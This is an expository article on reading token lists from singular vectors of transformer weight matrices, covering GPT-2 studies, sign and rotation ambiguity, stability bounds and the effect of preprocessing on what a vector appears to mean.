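# Token readouts of singular vectors as evidence of what a model component does, and how to validate them

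## How a singular vector is turned into a list of tokens

A token readout is a short list of tokens (words and word fragments) that researchers use to label a direction inside a language model. To get one, they factor one of the model's weight matrices into singular vectors, multiply one of those vectors by the matrix that scores the model's vocabulary, and keep the highest-scoring tokens. This doesn't require running the model on any text. If the list is "dog, puppy, kennel", researchers usually infer that the part of the model the weight matrix came from has something to do with dogs.

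### The parts of a transformer

GPT-style language models are transformers that split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and predict the next token. GPT-2, the OpenAI model used in much of this research, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At each token position, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector that represents that token. Each attention head and MLP layer takes the residual stream as input and adds its output back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced this description, and later work mostly follows it. Below, "component" means an attention head, an MLP layer, or one of the weight matrices in either.

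Attention heads move information from one position to another. A head's QK (query-key) matrix compares the vectors at two positions, and the resulting scores determine how much weight each earlier position gets. Its OV matrix, the product of the head's output and value matrices, determines what the head writes. The head sums the residual stream vectors, weighted by attention, and multiplies the sum by the OV matrix. Both dimensions of this matrix equal the width of the residual stream, but its rank is low because the head first projects its input into a smaller space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions.

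An MLP layer processes each position separately. Its input matrix, W_in, maps the residual stream to a larger set of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. Each neuron's value goes through a nonlinear function, and an output matrix, W_out, maps the results back to the residual stream.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix, W_U, turns the final residual stream into one score per vocabulary token. These scores are the logits, which a further function converts to probabilities. Because the residual stream is a sum, the logits are too. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write them as the contribution of the original embedding plus one contribution from each head and each MLP layer. Token readouts rely on the fact that multiplying a single component's output by W_U therefore gives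 that component's share of the logits.

Before each component, and again before the unembedding, GPT-2 applies layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean from the residual stream vector, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned gain and offset to each coordinate. The division changes only the vector's magnitude, but the mean subtraction and the gain can also change its direction. A careful analyst therefore folds those two into the matrix that follows, as Ferrando and colleagues also describe. The division then multiplies every token's score by the same positive number, which varies with the input but doesn't affect the ranking. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) leaves out layer normalisation entirely, on the ground that it changes only the magnitude of an update, which is true only of the division.

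### The singular value decomposition

The singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites any matrix M as a sum of simple terms:

M = σ₁w₁r₁ᵀ + σ₂w₂r₂ᵀ + σ₃w₃r₃ᵀ + …

Every w and every r is a vector of length one. The w's are all at right angles to one another, and so are the r's. The numbers σ are non-negative and run from largest to smallest. Applying M to an input x shows what each term does:

Mx = σ₁(r₁·x)w₁ + σ₂(r₂·x)w₂ + σ₃(r₃·x)w₃ + …

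The term takes the dot product of the input with r, scales it by σ, and outputs that amount of w. Here r is the read direction, w the write direction and σ the singular value. The dot product r·x is the coefficient, and it is the only part of the term that depends on the input. (For an attention head, x is the attention-weighted sum of residual stream vectors.)

The online tutorial *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* compares each term to an MLP neuron, which also has an input direction that it responds to and an output direction that it adds. Unlike a neuron, an SVD term has no nonlinearity. Neurons also generally outnumber the dimensions they read from, so their directions cannot all be at right angles to each other the way SVD directions are. People look at the largest singular values first because, as the tutorial explains, keeping only the first k terms of the sum gives the closest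 rank-k approximation to M. However, this measure of closeness treats every input direction as equally likely, and a trained model's actual inputs are far from evenly spread.

Most papers speak of "left" and "right" singular vectors, but which of them is the read direction and which is the write direction depends on whether activations are written as columns or rows. Elhage and colleagues use columns, so their left vector is the write direction. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, use rows, so their left vector is the read direction and their right vector is the write direction. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, presented at ICML in 2026, uses "detector" and "effector" vectors for much the same pair. The terms "read direction" and "write direction" each keep their meaning under either convention.

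### The readout, step by step

1. Choose a weight matrix, such as the OV matrix of one head or the W_out of one MLP layer.
2. Factor it with the SVD.
3. Pick a term and take the vector that lives in the residual stream. For W_out this is the write direction, since the read direction is a pattern over neurons. For W_in it is the read direction. An OV matrix has both ends in the residual stream, and the write direction is the one that bears on the output.
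4. Multiply that vector by the unembedding matrix. The result, W_U w, has one score for every token in the vocabulary.
5. Sort the scores and keep the k highest. Many researchers also keep the k lowest, because the SVD leaves the sign of each pair of directions open and either end of the ranking may carry the interesting words.

The sorted list is cut to k tokens for the sake of human readers, as Dar and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody can read through 50,000 entries.

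A list from W_in needs to be read with some care because it describes inputs that the layer responds to, while the unembedding is built for outputs. Using the unembedding this way is easier to justify in GPT-2, where one matrix serves as both embedding and unembedding. The algebra for read directions strictly requires an inverse of the embedding matrix. Dar and colleagues found that the top k entries from the usual choice, the pseudo-inverse, represented the whole vector poorly, and they used the plain transpose, which did better in GPT-2 medium.

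For write directions the justification is more direct. Ahmad and colleagues expand a head's output into its SVD terms and multiply each by the unembedding. In the notation above, one term adds

σ(r·x) W_U w

to the logits, if nothing in between alters it. The vector W_U w comes from the weights alone and never changes. The input decides only how much of it the head adds, and with which sign.

### A toy example

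Take a model with a two-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of five tokens. One of its heads has this OV matrix, written row by row:

M = [0.96, 2.28; 1.72, 0.96]

Its SVD has two terms. The first has singular value 3, read direction (0.6, 0.8) and write direction (0.8, 0.6). The second has singular value 1, read direction (0.8, −0.6) and write direction (−0.6, 0.8). Each token has a two-number vector in the unembedding, and its score is the dot product of that vector with the write direction. The vector for "dog" is (3, 1), so its score for the first write direction is 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 3.0.

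| Token | Vector in the unembedding | Score on first write direction | Score on second write direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (3, 1) | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| puppy | (2, 2) | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| the | (1, −1) | 0.2 | −1.4 |
| invoice | (−3, 0) | −2.4 | 1.8 |
| tax | (−2, −2) | −2.8 | −0.4 |

With k = 2, the first write direction gives "dog, puppy" at the top and "tax, invoice" at the bottom, which is easy to label as pets versus paperwork. The second direction gives "invoice, puppy" at the top and "the, dog" at the bottom, and most people would call it uninterpretable. Both directions come from the same matrix, and the same arithmetic produces both lists.

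The token list is the same for every input, but the first term's effect on the logits depends on the input. If x = (1, 0.5), the coefficient on the first read direction is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, so the first term adds 3 × 1 × 3.0 = 9 to the logit of "dog" and subtracts 8.4 from the logit of "tax". If x = (−1, −0.5), the coefficient is −1, so the same term lowers the logit of "dog" by 9 and raises that of "tax" by 8.4. If x = (0.8, −0.6), the coefficient is zero and the head writes nothing along the "dog, puppy" direction.

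### Where the method came from

*interpreting GPT* (2020), a blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, introduced the "logit lens", a way to read a model's intermediate states through its own vocabulary. The lens takes the residual stream partway through GPT-2 and applies the final scoring step, skipping the remaining layers. The early layers gave nonsense or simple guesses, and later layers moved towards the final prediction, often getting close well before the end. The post explains that the method is not guaranteed to work, because a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and compute exactly the same function, yet yield gibberish under the lens. It argues that transformers tend not to do this because each layer adds a change to its input, so there is little reason for the coordinates to change between layers. The lens works less well on some models. *Eliciting Latent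 Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that in GPT-Neo-2.7B it produced nothing interpretable before layer 21.

The logit lens requires running the model on some text. Later work projected the model's weights directly, without running it. In 2021, Mor Geva's group described the MLP layer as a kind of memory, in which each neuron detects a pattern and adds a stored value vector (its column of W_out) to the residual stream. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) found that these value vectors often promote tokens with a recognisable theme, and used this finding to cut GPT-2's toxicity by almost half. Dar and colleagues extended the projection to all the weights, including the attention matrices.

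For attention heads, Dar and colleagues split each OV matrix into rank-one pieces, one for each dimension of the narrow space inside the head. Those pieces are somewhat arbitrary. Rotating the space between the value and output matrices changes the pieces and their token lists, but not the head's behaviour, because there is no nonlinear function between the two matrices. The SVD avoids this problem because it works on the product of the matrices, which the rotation does not affect. In November 2022, researchers applied the projection to singular vectors of GPT-2's OV and MLP matrices and reported that many of the token lists had clear themes.

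The technique is still in use. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) applies the SVD directly to the unembedding matrix. Each write direction then already has one entry per token, so the multiplication in step four is unnecessary and the whole readout takes a few lines of code.

### Three claims that a readout is asked to support

Suppose a head in a real model has a write direction whose token list is "dog, puppy, kennel". A researcher might conclude only that adding this direction to the final residual stream raises the logits of these tokens more than those of other tokens. This claim is about the model's weights, and the researcher can check it with one matrix multiplication after accounting for layer normalisation.

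Saying that the head writes the concept of dogs is a much larger claim. It requires that the list stand for a concept and that the head actually add the direction, with the right sign, on text where dogs come up. The list doesn't establish either, because sorting 50,257 scores produces a top ten for any vector. Elhage and colleagues also found that, in large models, token embeddings and unembeddings mostly interact with a fairly small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, which leaves most of the space free for components to pass information to one another. A direction used for this purpose may also get a token list that has little to do with the information it carries.

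The most ambitious claim is that the head does a particular job in the model, such as making it mention dogs when they are relevant, and that the model would behave differently without the head. But later layers may amplify or cancel what the head writes. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons clear space by reading information from the residual stream and writing its negative, so a head with a list full of dog words could be removing information about dogs that an earlier layer wrote. Ahmad and colleagues concede that a correlation between their directions and the model's behaviour does not show that the directions cause it, and they go on to intervene on them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rate vocabulary projection as "correlational" in their survey of interpretability methods, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*. They recommend such methods, which take little compute,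 for screening and forming hypotheses, and causal methods for anything firmer.

The claims therefore require different evidence. Matrix multiplication is enough to show which tokens a direction favours. Showing that a component writes a concept requires comparing its token list with what chance would produce and measuring the coefficients on real text. Showing what the component does in the model requires an experiment that changes the direction while the model runs.

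## The original evidence that the lists are meaningful

Much of researchers' confidence in these token lists comes from a November 2022 study of GPT-2's singular vectors by Beren Millidge and Sid Black, then at the AI company Conjecture. *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD* (Manvi and Tajreen, 2026) still cites it as prior work.

Millidge and Black tried the code released with an earlier paper, which projected the output weights of single neurons onto the vocabulary. They found that most neurons gave mixed lists of tokens and that the paper's best examples were cherry-picked. They suspected that models store concepts as directions spread across many neurons, and that the largest singular vectors of a weight matrix would be among those directions. They estimated that 70 to 80% of the top 50 singular vectors in GPT-2's later layers are highly interpretable.

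### What the lists looked like

Most of the examples come from GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each. In layer 22, near the output, head 10 gave lists about reading and writing. Its second direction gave words about writing, the third and fourth gave recordings and recording methods, the fifth and sixth gave newspapers, journals and reading, and the seventh gave social media, especially Twitter. Head 8 in the same layer gave lists of countries, cities and other places, apart from one direction about computer operating systems. Head 3 had no overall subject, but several of its directions had clear ones, such as frost, rain and dogs.

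Millidge and Black concluded that a head often handles one broad subject and that its singular vectors divide the subject up. One head in layer 19 had lists about lawsuits, prisons, insurance and marriages, so it looked to them like a head for law. They present this as an untested impression from reading a great many lists.

Often both ends of a ranking were readable. Head 3 in layer 22 had a direction with fire words at one end and ice words at the other. Millidge and Black suggest that the model loses little by making two such subjects share a direction, because they rarely come up together. Labelling this direction "fire" would describe at best half of it, because the sign of the coefficient determines whether the head promotes fire words or ice words.

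The MLP matrices also gave readable lists. In one layer's W_in, the third direction was about politics and the fourth about online businesses. The subjects within a layer were mostly unrelated, which Millidge and Black attributed to the model having so few MLP layers to cover every subject. The lists also stayed readable further down the ranking of singular values than those from the OV matrices. Some still made sense past the fiftieth direction, though by about the hundredth most did not.

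Many of the lists had no clear meaning. Head 2 in layer 22 gave some punctuation patterns but also many lists that nobody could interpret. The lists got steadily worse in earlier layers, and by about layer 5 most directions were uninterpretable. The readable lists in early layers often reflected grammar or spelling more than subject matter, such as adverbs ending in "-ly", pronouns, numbers, or word fragments.

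The method failed most clearly on QK matrices. Millidge and Black's explanation is that these matrices mostly deal with the structure of a text. An induction head, for instance, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token so that the model can repeat whatever followed it. It does this for any token, so a list of particular tokens can't describe what its QK matrix does. An unreadable list is therefore weak evidence that a direction does nothing.

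### Labelling 960 directions by hand

A few good examples among GPT-2 medium's 384 attention heads prove little, so Millidge and Black also went through one type of matrix from the first layer to the last. They chose W_in, of which the model has only 24, and read the token lists for 40 directions in each, 960 in all. They marked a direction as interpretable if roughly 70 to 80% of its tokens fitted one semantic theme. They rejected polysemantic directions, meaning those with several unrelated themes, and usually rejected directions with vague themes or noisy lists. This took about six hours, or a little over 20 seconds per direction.

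The share of interpretable directions rose almost steadily from the early layers to the late ones. It also varied with the order of the singular values. The first direction was usually uninterpretable, because its list tended to contain very common or very rare tokens. The directions after it were interpretable most often, and the share fell again further down the order.

The rule is fairly strict, and it counts doubtful cases as failures, which biases the result against the method. But it is subjective. The people who proposed the method set the threshold and did the labelling, and they don't report how often two readers agreed. They describe the labels as quite noisy.

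### Labelling with GPT-3

Labelling the OV matrices of GPT-2 medium in the same way, with 50 directions per head, would have meant 19,200 lists and about 100 hours of work. Millidge and Black looked for a labeller that could scale, and settled on a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Their procedure had three steps:

1. Show GPT-3 the token list and ask what most of the words have in common. The prompt presents this as a verbal aptitude test and gives worked examples, most of them with the answer that the words share no meaning.
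2. Show GPT-3 the list again with the proposed theme, using a separate "verifier" prompt that asks whether the theme is correct.
3. Count the direction as interpretable only if GPT-3 named a theme and the verifier accepted it.

The test covered the first 30 directions of the MLP matrices in every layer of GPT-2 small, medium and large. About 70 to 80% of directions passed. The similar figure in the hand-labelling rule is a share of the tokens in one list, not a share of directions. The pass rate was often around 40 to 50% in early layers and 80 to 90% in later ones, and it was about the same for the small model as for the large one.

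Millidge and Black report several faults in this labeller. GPT-3 made up themes for lists that had none when the prompt contained too many positive examples, and labelled every list meaningless when it contained too many negative ones. If one of the examples was about fire, it tended to give fire as the theme of unrelated lists, and adding a single example sometimes made the answers much worse. Drawing several answers and keeping the best didn't help, because GPT-3 was very confident even when it was plainly wrong. The verifier caught some of the invented themes but also rejected some sensible ones, and Millidge and Black think the remaining errors still lean towards labelling too many directions interpretable.

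They also had no correct answers to score GPT-3 against, because their own labels were debatable and they sometimes preferred GPT-3's. Instead, they spot-checked its answers on cases they knew. The 70 to 80% figure therefore has an unknown error and is probably too high.

### Where the two sets of labels disagree

| | By hand | With GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 small, medium and large |
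| Matrices | W_in | W_in and W_out |
| Directions per matrix | 40 | 30 |
| Test | Roughly 70–80% of tokens fit one theme | GPT-3 names a theme and the verifier accepts it |
| Trend with depth | Almost steady rise | Noisy rise, with a dip in the final layers |
| Trend with rank | Low for the first direction, then high, then falling | Flat, at about 70–80% |

The two methods give broadly similar results for depth but different results for rank (a direction's place in the order of singular values), a difference that Millidge and Black call a major inconsistency.

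Their prompts may be part of the reason. One of the worked examples is a list of very common tokens, such as "the", "and" and "of", mixed with punctuation marks. The supplied answer is that most of these words are prepositions, though only five of the fifteen entries are. The first singular vector often produces this kind of list. Millidge and Black marked such lists uninterpretable when they labelled by hand, but they included one in the GPT-3 prompt as a successful example. The verifier prompt also allows a grammatical pattern in place of a theme. In one of its examples, "verbs" is given as a correct label for a list that includes "hopeless" and "darkest".

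That could explain why the first direction did better with GPT-3. It doesn't explain the decline that the hand labels show further down.

Neither exercise covered 50 directions per matrix, so the estimate for the top 50 goes beyond what Millidge and Black systematically labelled. More importantly, neither covered the OV matrices. Attention heads are the components people are most tempted to describe as having a subject, but Millidge and Black give only examples as evidence that the lists for these heads are coherent.

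### What Millidge and Black tested besides coherence

They also applied the readout to random Gaussian matrices and saw no themes. When they removed a "fire" direction from one head, the probability of the word "fire" dropped.

They also built a search tool that turns a query, such as a few fire words, into a vector. The tool compares that vector with the singular vectors of the model's matrices by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. It returns every direction above 0.15. Searching for fire words turned up the fire direction, and also ice and rain, which had strong negative similarities. The tool is useful for finding directions, but it adds little evidence about what they do. The search uses the same vocabulary vectors as the readout, so a direction with fire words in its list should match a query made of fire words.

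When Millidge and Black converted a singular vector's top tokens back into a vector, the result had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the original, an angle of about 60 degrees. They were unsure why. The conversion method may be part of the reason, but at least with this method, a direction's top tokens were not enough to recover the direction.

### Reading both ends of an attention head

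Molina (2023), in *Traveling Words*, read both sides of each OV matrix, whereas Millidge and Black had read only one. Molina treats a head as a lookup table, with the read direction as the key and the write direction as the value. If that is right, the two token lists of a single SVD term should make sense together.

Molina examined layers 0, 5 and 11 (the final layer) of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. Each pair has two possible signs, and Molina kept the one whose write direction came closest to some token's embedding. This gives one pair of lists per term, but it may also bias the results slightly in the method's favor, because it picks the sign that best matches a token.

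Layer 0 had no interpretable heads. Layer 5 had one, with terms from politics and chemistry. In layer 11, nine of the 12 heads were interpretable, for a total of ten out of 36. The best example is head 3 of layer 11, where most terms concerned jobs or industries. "Dairy" at the read end was paired with "USDA", the US Department of Agriculture, at the write end, "engine" with "drivers", and "trading" with "Sales". These pairs are more informative than a single list because they suggest what the head responds to as well as what it adds.

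Of the nine interpretable heads, four had a subject in the ordinary sense: gender words, places, jobs, and people's names. Another four dealt with formatting and punctuation, letters and numbers, or the beginnings and endings of words, and the last returned tokens similar to its input. Molina gives no numerical threshold for calling a head interpretable, and Millidge and Black required a semantic theme when labelling by hand, so their figures and Molina's aren't directly comparable. Both studies find that readable lists are concentrated in the later layers.

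Molina had slightly more success with QK matrices. In layer 0, one head had a term linking tokens such as "class" and "import" to "Python" and another linking "Video" to "Nikon" and "camera". In the last layer, the query side of the QK matrices showed the same themes as the OV matrices, but the key side showed no clear patterns.

Molina also measured what whole matrices do to words, using the embeddings of the 100 most common English nouns, adjusted for each layer's normalisation. Molina multiplied each one by a head's OV matrix, added the biases and the noun's original embedding, applied the model's final normalisation and looked up the nearest tokens. For the last layer, the outputs were consistent with the themes of the singular vectors. This is better evidence than a readable list because it checks the label against the head's output for inputs that Molina did not choose to fit the label.

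This test still differs from how the head behaves in use. By the last layer, the residual stream contains the output of every earlier layer and may look nothing like a bare noun embedding. The test also feeds in one noun at a time, whereas a head in use mixes several positions. Molina raises this limitation when discussing layer 5. Because the procedure adds the noun's own embedding back before the lookup, a head that writes very little will seem to preserve the noun's meaning. This complicates Molina's finding that most heads in layer 0 turn "time" into "time" and "life" into "life".

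In the last layer, Molina found that in most cases the heads with the largest outputs were those promoting common tokens such as "the" and "and". Molina had expected the largest outputs to come from the heads that preserved a noun's meaning, since the layer as a whole preserved it. A researcher who ranks heads by how interesting their lists look could easily overlook the heads with the largest outputs.

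### Pairing directions in MLP layers

Min Xue and Artur Andrzejak apply the pairing idea to MLP layers in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*. They split the layer's weight matrices into rank-one units, each with a detector and an effector, which correspond roughly to a read and a write direction. A label for such a unit has two parts, like Molina's "Dairy" and "USDA". It is a more specific claim than a label for one list, because it links a kind of input to the kind of output it leads to.

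Xue and Andrzejak also use Subspace Contribution Analysis to estimate how much each unit directly and causally contributes to the model's predictions, which neither a single list nor a pair can show. Across the GPT-2 family, they report that their method finds the dominant pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that first train an auxiliary model. That model is usually a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few active features. Their method is faster because it works directly on weights that already exist.

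A contribution score measures how much a unit affects a prediction. A high score is a reason to explain the unit, but a label is a claim about what the unit means and still needs its own test, because the unit may have a large effect for reasons that its top tokens don't reveal. A unit with a coherent list of top tokens may also contribute very little to the prediction.

### What coherence establishes

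Related words tend to have similar vectors in a language model's unembedding, so a direction that points towards "dog" will usually point towards "puppy" and "kennel" as well. A coherent list shows that the direction points towards a cluster of these similar vectors. If most directions in a layer do this, the pattern is worth explaining.

The lists' coherence need not come from anything particular to the component. Latent semantic analysis, an older technique for searching documents, applies the SVD to a table of how often each word occurs in each document. It also produces directions with recognisable themes, at least after a further rotation, without involving a language model. A reader responding to Millidge and Black's study made this comparison and suggested that some of the coherence in early layers may likewise reflect which words tend to occur together in text.

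A coherent list also doesn't show that the model uses the direction. As Millidge and Black acknowledge, you can't tell from the weights alone what a model does with a given input. Manvi and Tajreen make a related criticism of this line of work, including Xue and Andrzejak's. They argue that researchers have mostly used the SVD as an interpretive tool, without fairly testing which way of decomposing a matrix yields directions that matter on ordinary text.

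Millidge and Black accepted that a mixture of several singular vectors might capture a model's real semantic processing better than any single one, and that their method could not rule this out. The SVD would not isolate that mixture, and each vector in it could still have a readable list.

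## Whether a singular vector is a well-defined unit

Before reading tokens from a singular vector, a researcher needs to know whether an equally correct calculation could have given a different vector. A matrix has unique singular values, but the signs of its singular vectors are arbitrary, and vectors with nearly equal singular values can mix with one another. The way a researcher prepares the weights also changes the matrix being decomposed. Even a stable vector may combine several concepts, because the SVD returns orthogonal directions whatever the model has learned.

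### The sign is arbitrary

One term of the SVD is σwrᵀ. Reversing both vectors leaves it unchanged:

σ(−w)(−r)ᵀ = σwrᵀ

Software returns one of the two versions, and the choice has no meaning. But flipping the sign reverses the token ranking in the readout, because W_U(−w) = −W_U w. For the first write direction in the earlier toy example, another program could return (−0.8, −0.6) instead of (0.8, 0.6), and a researcher who read only the top of the list would then label the direction "paperwork" instead of "pets".

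Reversing both singular vectors flips the sign of the coefficient r·x along with the write direction, so the term's effect on the logits stays the same. A write direction alone therefore doesn't show which tokens the head promotes and which it suppresses. To say that a head promotes dog words, you have to run it on text and check the sign of the coefficient. If the coefficient is positive for some inputs and negative for others, the head promotes tokens from each end of the ranking on different inputs, and the label has to cover both ends.

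Researchers deal with the sign in different ways. Molina's rule of keeping the version closest to a token embedding makes the lists reproducible, but it does not account for the coefficient's sign on real text. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) compare the singular vectors of QK matrices with known concept vectors, and report the absolute value of the cosine similarity in many of their results. They note that when a pair of singular vectors matches a pair of concepts, the two similarities are either both positive or both negative. A pair with opposite signs would lower the attention score instead of raising it, and taking absolute values would hide this difference.

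*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also ignores the sign when correlating projections onto singular vectors with other quantities, but it treats a vector's positive and negative directions as two separate features when describing what the vector stands for. This fits Millidge and Black's direction with fire words at one end and ice words at the other. It also doubles the number of labels, and each label needs evidence that the coefficient takes the corresponding sign in practice.

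The sign matters most when someone edits the model. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, factored the OV matrices of CLIP, a model that maps images and captions into a shared space. To make CLIP safer, they used a language model to rate how strongly each write direction related to unsafe content, from 1 to 5. They set the singular value to 0 for directions rated 4 or 5, and to −1 for those rated 3, to push the model's output away from the unsafe concept. Setting the value to 0 works under either sign, but setting it to −1 has the intended effect only on images where the coefficient is positive. Where the coefficient is negative, the edited head adds the unsafe direction.

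### Vectors with equal singular values can rotate

Suppose two terms have the same singular value σ. Pick any angle θ, write c for its cosine and s for its sine, and rotate both pairs of vectors by that angle:

w₁′ = cw₁ + sw₂, w₂′ = −sw₁ + cw₂

r₁′ = cr₁ + sr₂, r₂′ = −sr₁ + cr₂

Multiplying out the two new terms gives

w₁′r₁′ᵀ = c²w₁r₁ᵀ + cs(w₁r₂ᵀ + w₂r₁ᵀ) + s²w₂r₂ᵀ

w₂′r₂′ᵀ = s²w₁r₁ᵀ − cs(w₁r₂ᵀ + w₂r₁ᵀ) + c²w₂r₂ᵀ

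The middle terms cancel, and c² + s² = 1, so the sum is w₁r₁ᵀ + w₂r₂ᵀ again. The new vectors still have length one and are still at right angles, so they give an equally valid SVD. The matrix determines the plane that the two write directions span, but not the directions within it.

Rotating the singular vectors can change a token list completely. Suppose "dog" scores 3 on w₁ and 0 on w₂, while "tax" scores 0 on w₁ and 3 on w₂. After a rotation of 45 degrees, both words score about 2.1 on the first direction. On the second, "tax" scores about 2.1 and "dog" about −2.1. A researcher might call the first direction polysemantic and think that the second contrasts pets with taxes, even though another SVD of the same matrix puts the two words on separate directions.

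Exact ties are unlikely in a trained model, but near ties cause almost the same problem. Rotating the singular vectors for σ₁ and σ₂ by θ, while keeping the singular values fixed, changes the matrix by exactly (σ₁ − σ₂) sin θ, measured as the most the change can stretch a vector of length one. So when the gap between the values is small, a very small change in the weights can cause a large rotation of the vectors.

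Take the symmetric matrix

A = [10.02, 0.02; 0.02, 9.98]

The symmetric matrix with diagonal entries 10.02 and 9.98 and off-diagonal entries 0.02 has singular values of about 10.028 and 9.972. For a symmetric two-by-two matrix with positive eigenvalues, diagonal entries a and d, and off-diagonal entry b, the angle θ between the first singular vector and the horizontal axis satisfies tan 2θ = 2b/(a − d). In this example, tan 2θ = 0.04/0.04 = 1, so θ is 22.5 degrees and the singular vectors are about (0.92, 0.38) and (−0.38, 0.92). Without the off-diagonal 0.02, which is about a fifth of a percent of the diagonal entries, the vectors would lie exactly on the axes. If the diagonal entries were 15 and 5, the same 0.02 would rotate the vectors by only about a tenth of a degree.

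Rounding alone can cause changes of this size. Developers often store model weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Both 10.02 and 9.98 round to 10 in this format, so rounding A makes its diagonal entries equal and moves the vectors from 22.5 degrees to 45.

### How far a vector can move

Two classic theorems limit the rotation. The Davis-Kahan theorem covers the eigenvectors of symmetric matrices, and Wedin's theorem covers singular vectors. Let E be the change to a matrix M, with size ‖E‖. Franco and colleagues use Wedin's theorem in this form for the first pair of vectors:

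sin θ ≤ ‖E‖ / δ, where δ = σ₁(M) − σ₂(M + E)

The sine of the angle is at most the size of the change divided by the gap between singular values. For a vector after the first, the relevant gap is between its singular value and the closest one on either side.

In the example, let M be the matrix without its off-diagonal entries. Then ‖E‖ is 0.02 and δ is 10.02 − 9.972, or about 0.048. The bound allows a rotation of up to 24.5 degrees, and the actual rotation is 22.5 degrees. If you know only the original gap g, the bound becomes ‖E‖/(g − ‖E‖), because the change may narrow the gap. Here that is 0.02/0.02 = 1, which allows any rotation.

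A reader of Millidge and Black's study raised this problem because one of its graphs seemed to show an OV matrix with nearly all its singular values close to either 10 or 0. Millidge and Black replied that the graph was misleading. They said the matrix had 64 meaningful singular values, which fell roughly exponentially to about 0.6, and that none were close enough together to worry them.

That reply is stronger for the first vectors than for the last. The bound depends on the absolute gap between values, and when values are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, that gap shrinks as the values do. If 64 values fell evenly on that scale from 10 to 0.6, each would be about 4% smaller than the one before, and the gap would shrink from about 0.44 at the top to 0.03 at the bottom. A change of size 0.02 could then turn the first vector by at most about 3 degrees, but the bound would give no useful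 limit for the last few.

Singular vectors with small singular values can matter. When Franco and colleagues split the attention scores of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, into contributions from each singular vector pair, the largest contributions often came from pairs with some of the smallest singular values.

Several checks show whether a particular vector is safe to label:

1. Report its singular value and the gap to the nearest neighbour. A reader can then apply the bound.
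2. Add small random noise to the weights, repeat the SVD, and measure the angle between the old and new vectors, ignoring sign. The noise should be at least as large as the rounding error. Vectors may also swap places in the order, so each old vector should be compared with several new ones.
3. Repeat the calculation on another device and at another numerical precision.
4. If a few neighbouring vectors move, compare the subspace they span.

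The documentation for `SVDInterpreter`, a tool in the widely used interpretability library TransformerLens, warns that numerical instability makes its singular vectors inconsistent across devices. It doesn't explain further, but arbitrary signs and near-equal singular values could both contribute.

The subspace check can use the projection matrix P = w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ, which stays the same when the two vectors rotate within their plane. A token's scores on the two vectors can be combined by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. In the example with "dog" and "tax", this gives 3 for both words before and after any rotation. The combined score has no sign, so it can show that a head writes in a plane related to dogs and taxes, but not which of them it promotes. The bound also applies to subspaces, using the gap between the group of singular values and the rest. If the singular values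 were 6.02, 6.00, 5.98 and 3, the first three vectors would be individually unstable but would span a stable three-dimensional subspace.

Fine-tuning is a more demanding test than rounding because it changes the weights to fit new data. Gentile and colleagues fine-tuned the OV matrices in the last four layers of a CLIP model on pictures of flowers, pets and birds. Training mostly changed the singular values and rotated the singular vectors only slightly. This suggests that many singular vectors in that model are stable enough to study, but it doesn't show that any particular vector is stable if its singular value is close to another's.

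### Preprocessing changes the matrix

A researcher also has to choose which matrix to factor. The learned gain of the layer normalisation before a component can be kept separate or multiplied into the component's weight matrix. The model computes the same thing either way, but the weight matrix has a different SVD.

The first read and write directions of the matrix M = [2, 1; 1, 2] both lie at 45 degrees. If the layer normalisation before M has gains of 1 and 0.5, folding them in gives [2, 0.5; 1, 1], whose first read direction is at about 23 degrees and first write direction at about 33. Although the gain acts only on the input, it also changes the write direction, which changes the token list.

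Gentile and colleagues describe a careful version of the procedure:

1. Multiply the query, key and value weights by the gains of the preceding layer normalisation, and move its offset into their biases.
2. Leave out the division by the standard deviation.
3. Centre the weights that read from the residual stream, so that adding the same number to every coordinate of the input has no effect.
4. Centre the weights that write to the residual stream, so that the coordinates of each head's output sum to zero.

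The centring steps are harmless because every later component, and the final projection, subtracts the mean from its input. Without centring, a matrix could have a singular vector that ranks high in the SVD but has almost no effect on the model, because it points mostly along the direction this subtraction removes. Gentile and colleagues also pass each singular vector through the final layer normalisation and then subtract the average image embedding before comparing it with words. That average comes from a large image dataset, although they call the method data-free.

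Ahmad and colleagues include the bias in the SVD by adding a constant 1 to the input and an extra row, containing the bias, to the weight matrix. In their notation, an OV matrix for a model of width d then has d + 1 rows, and each read direction has an extra entry for the constant. Because of this entry, a read direction can be active even when the rest of the input is zero.

This involves choices that the model doesn't determine. An attention layer has one output bias shared by all its heads, and Ahmad and colleagues give each head an equal share. A different split would leave the layer's output unchanged but change the heads' SVDs. The constant that multiplies the bias is also a choice. Using 10 instead of 1 and dividing the bias by 10 gives the same output but different singular vectors.

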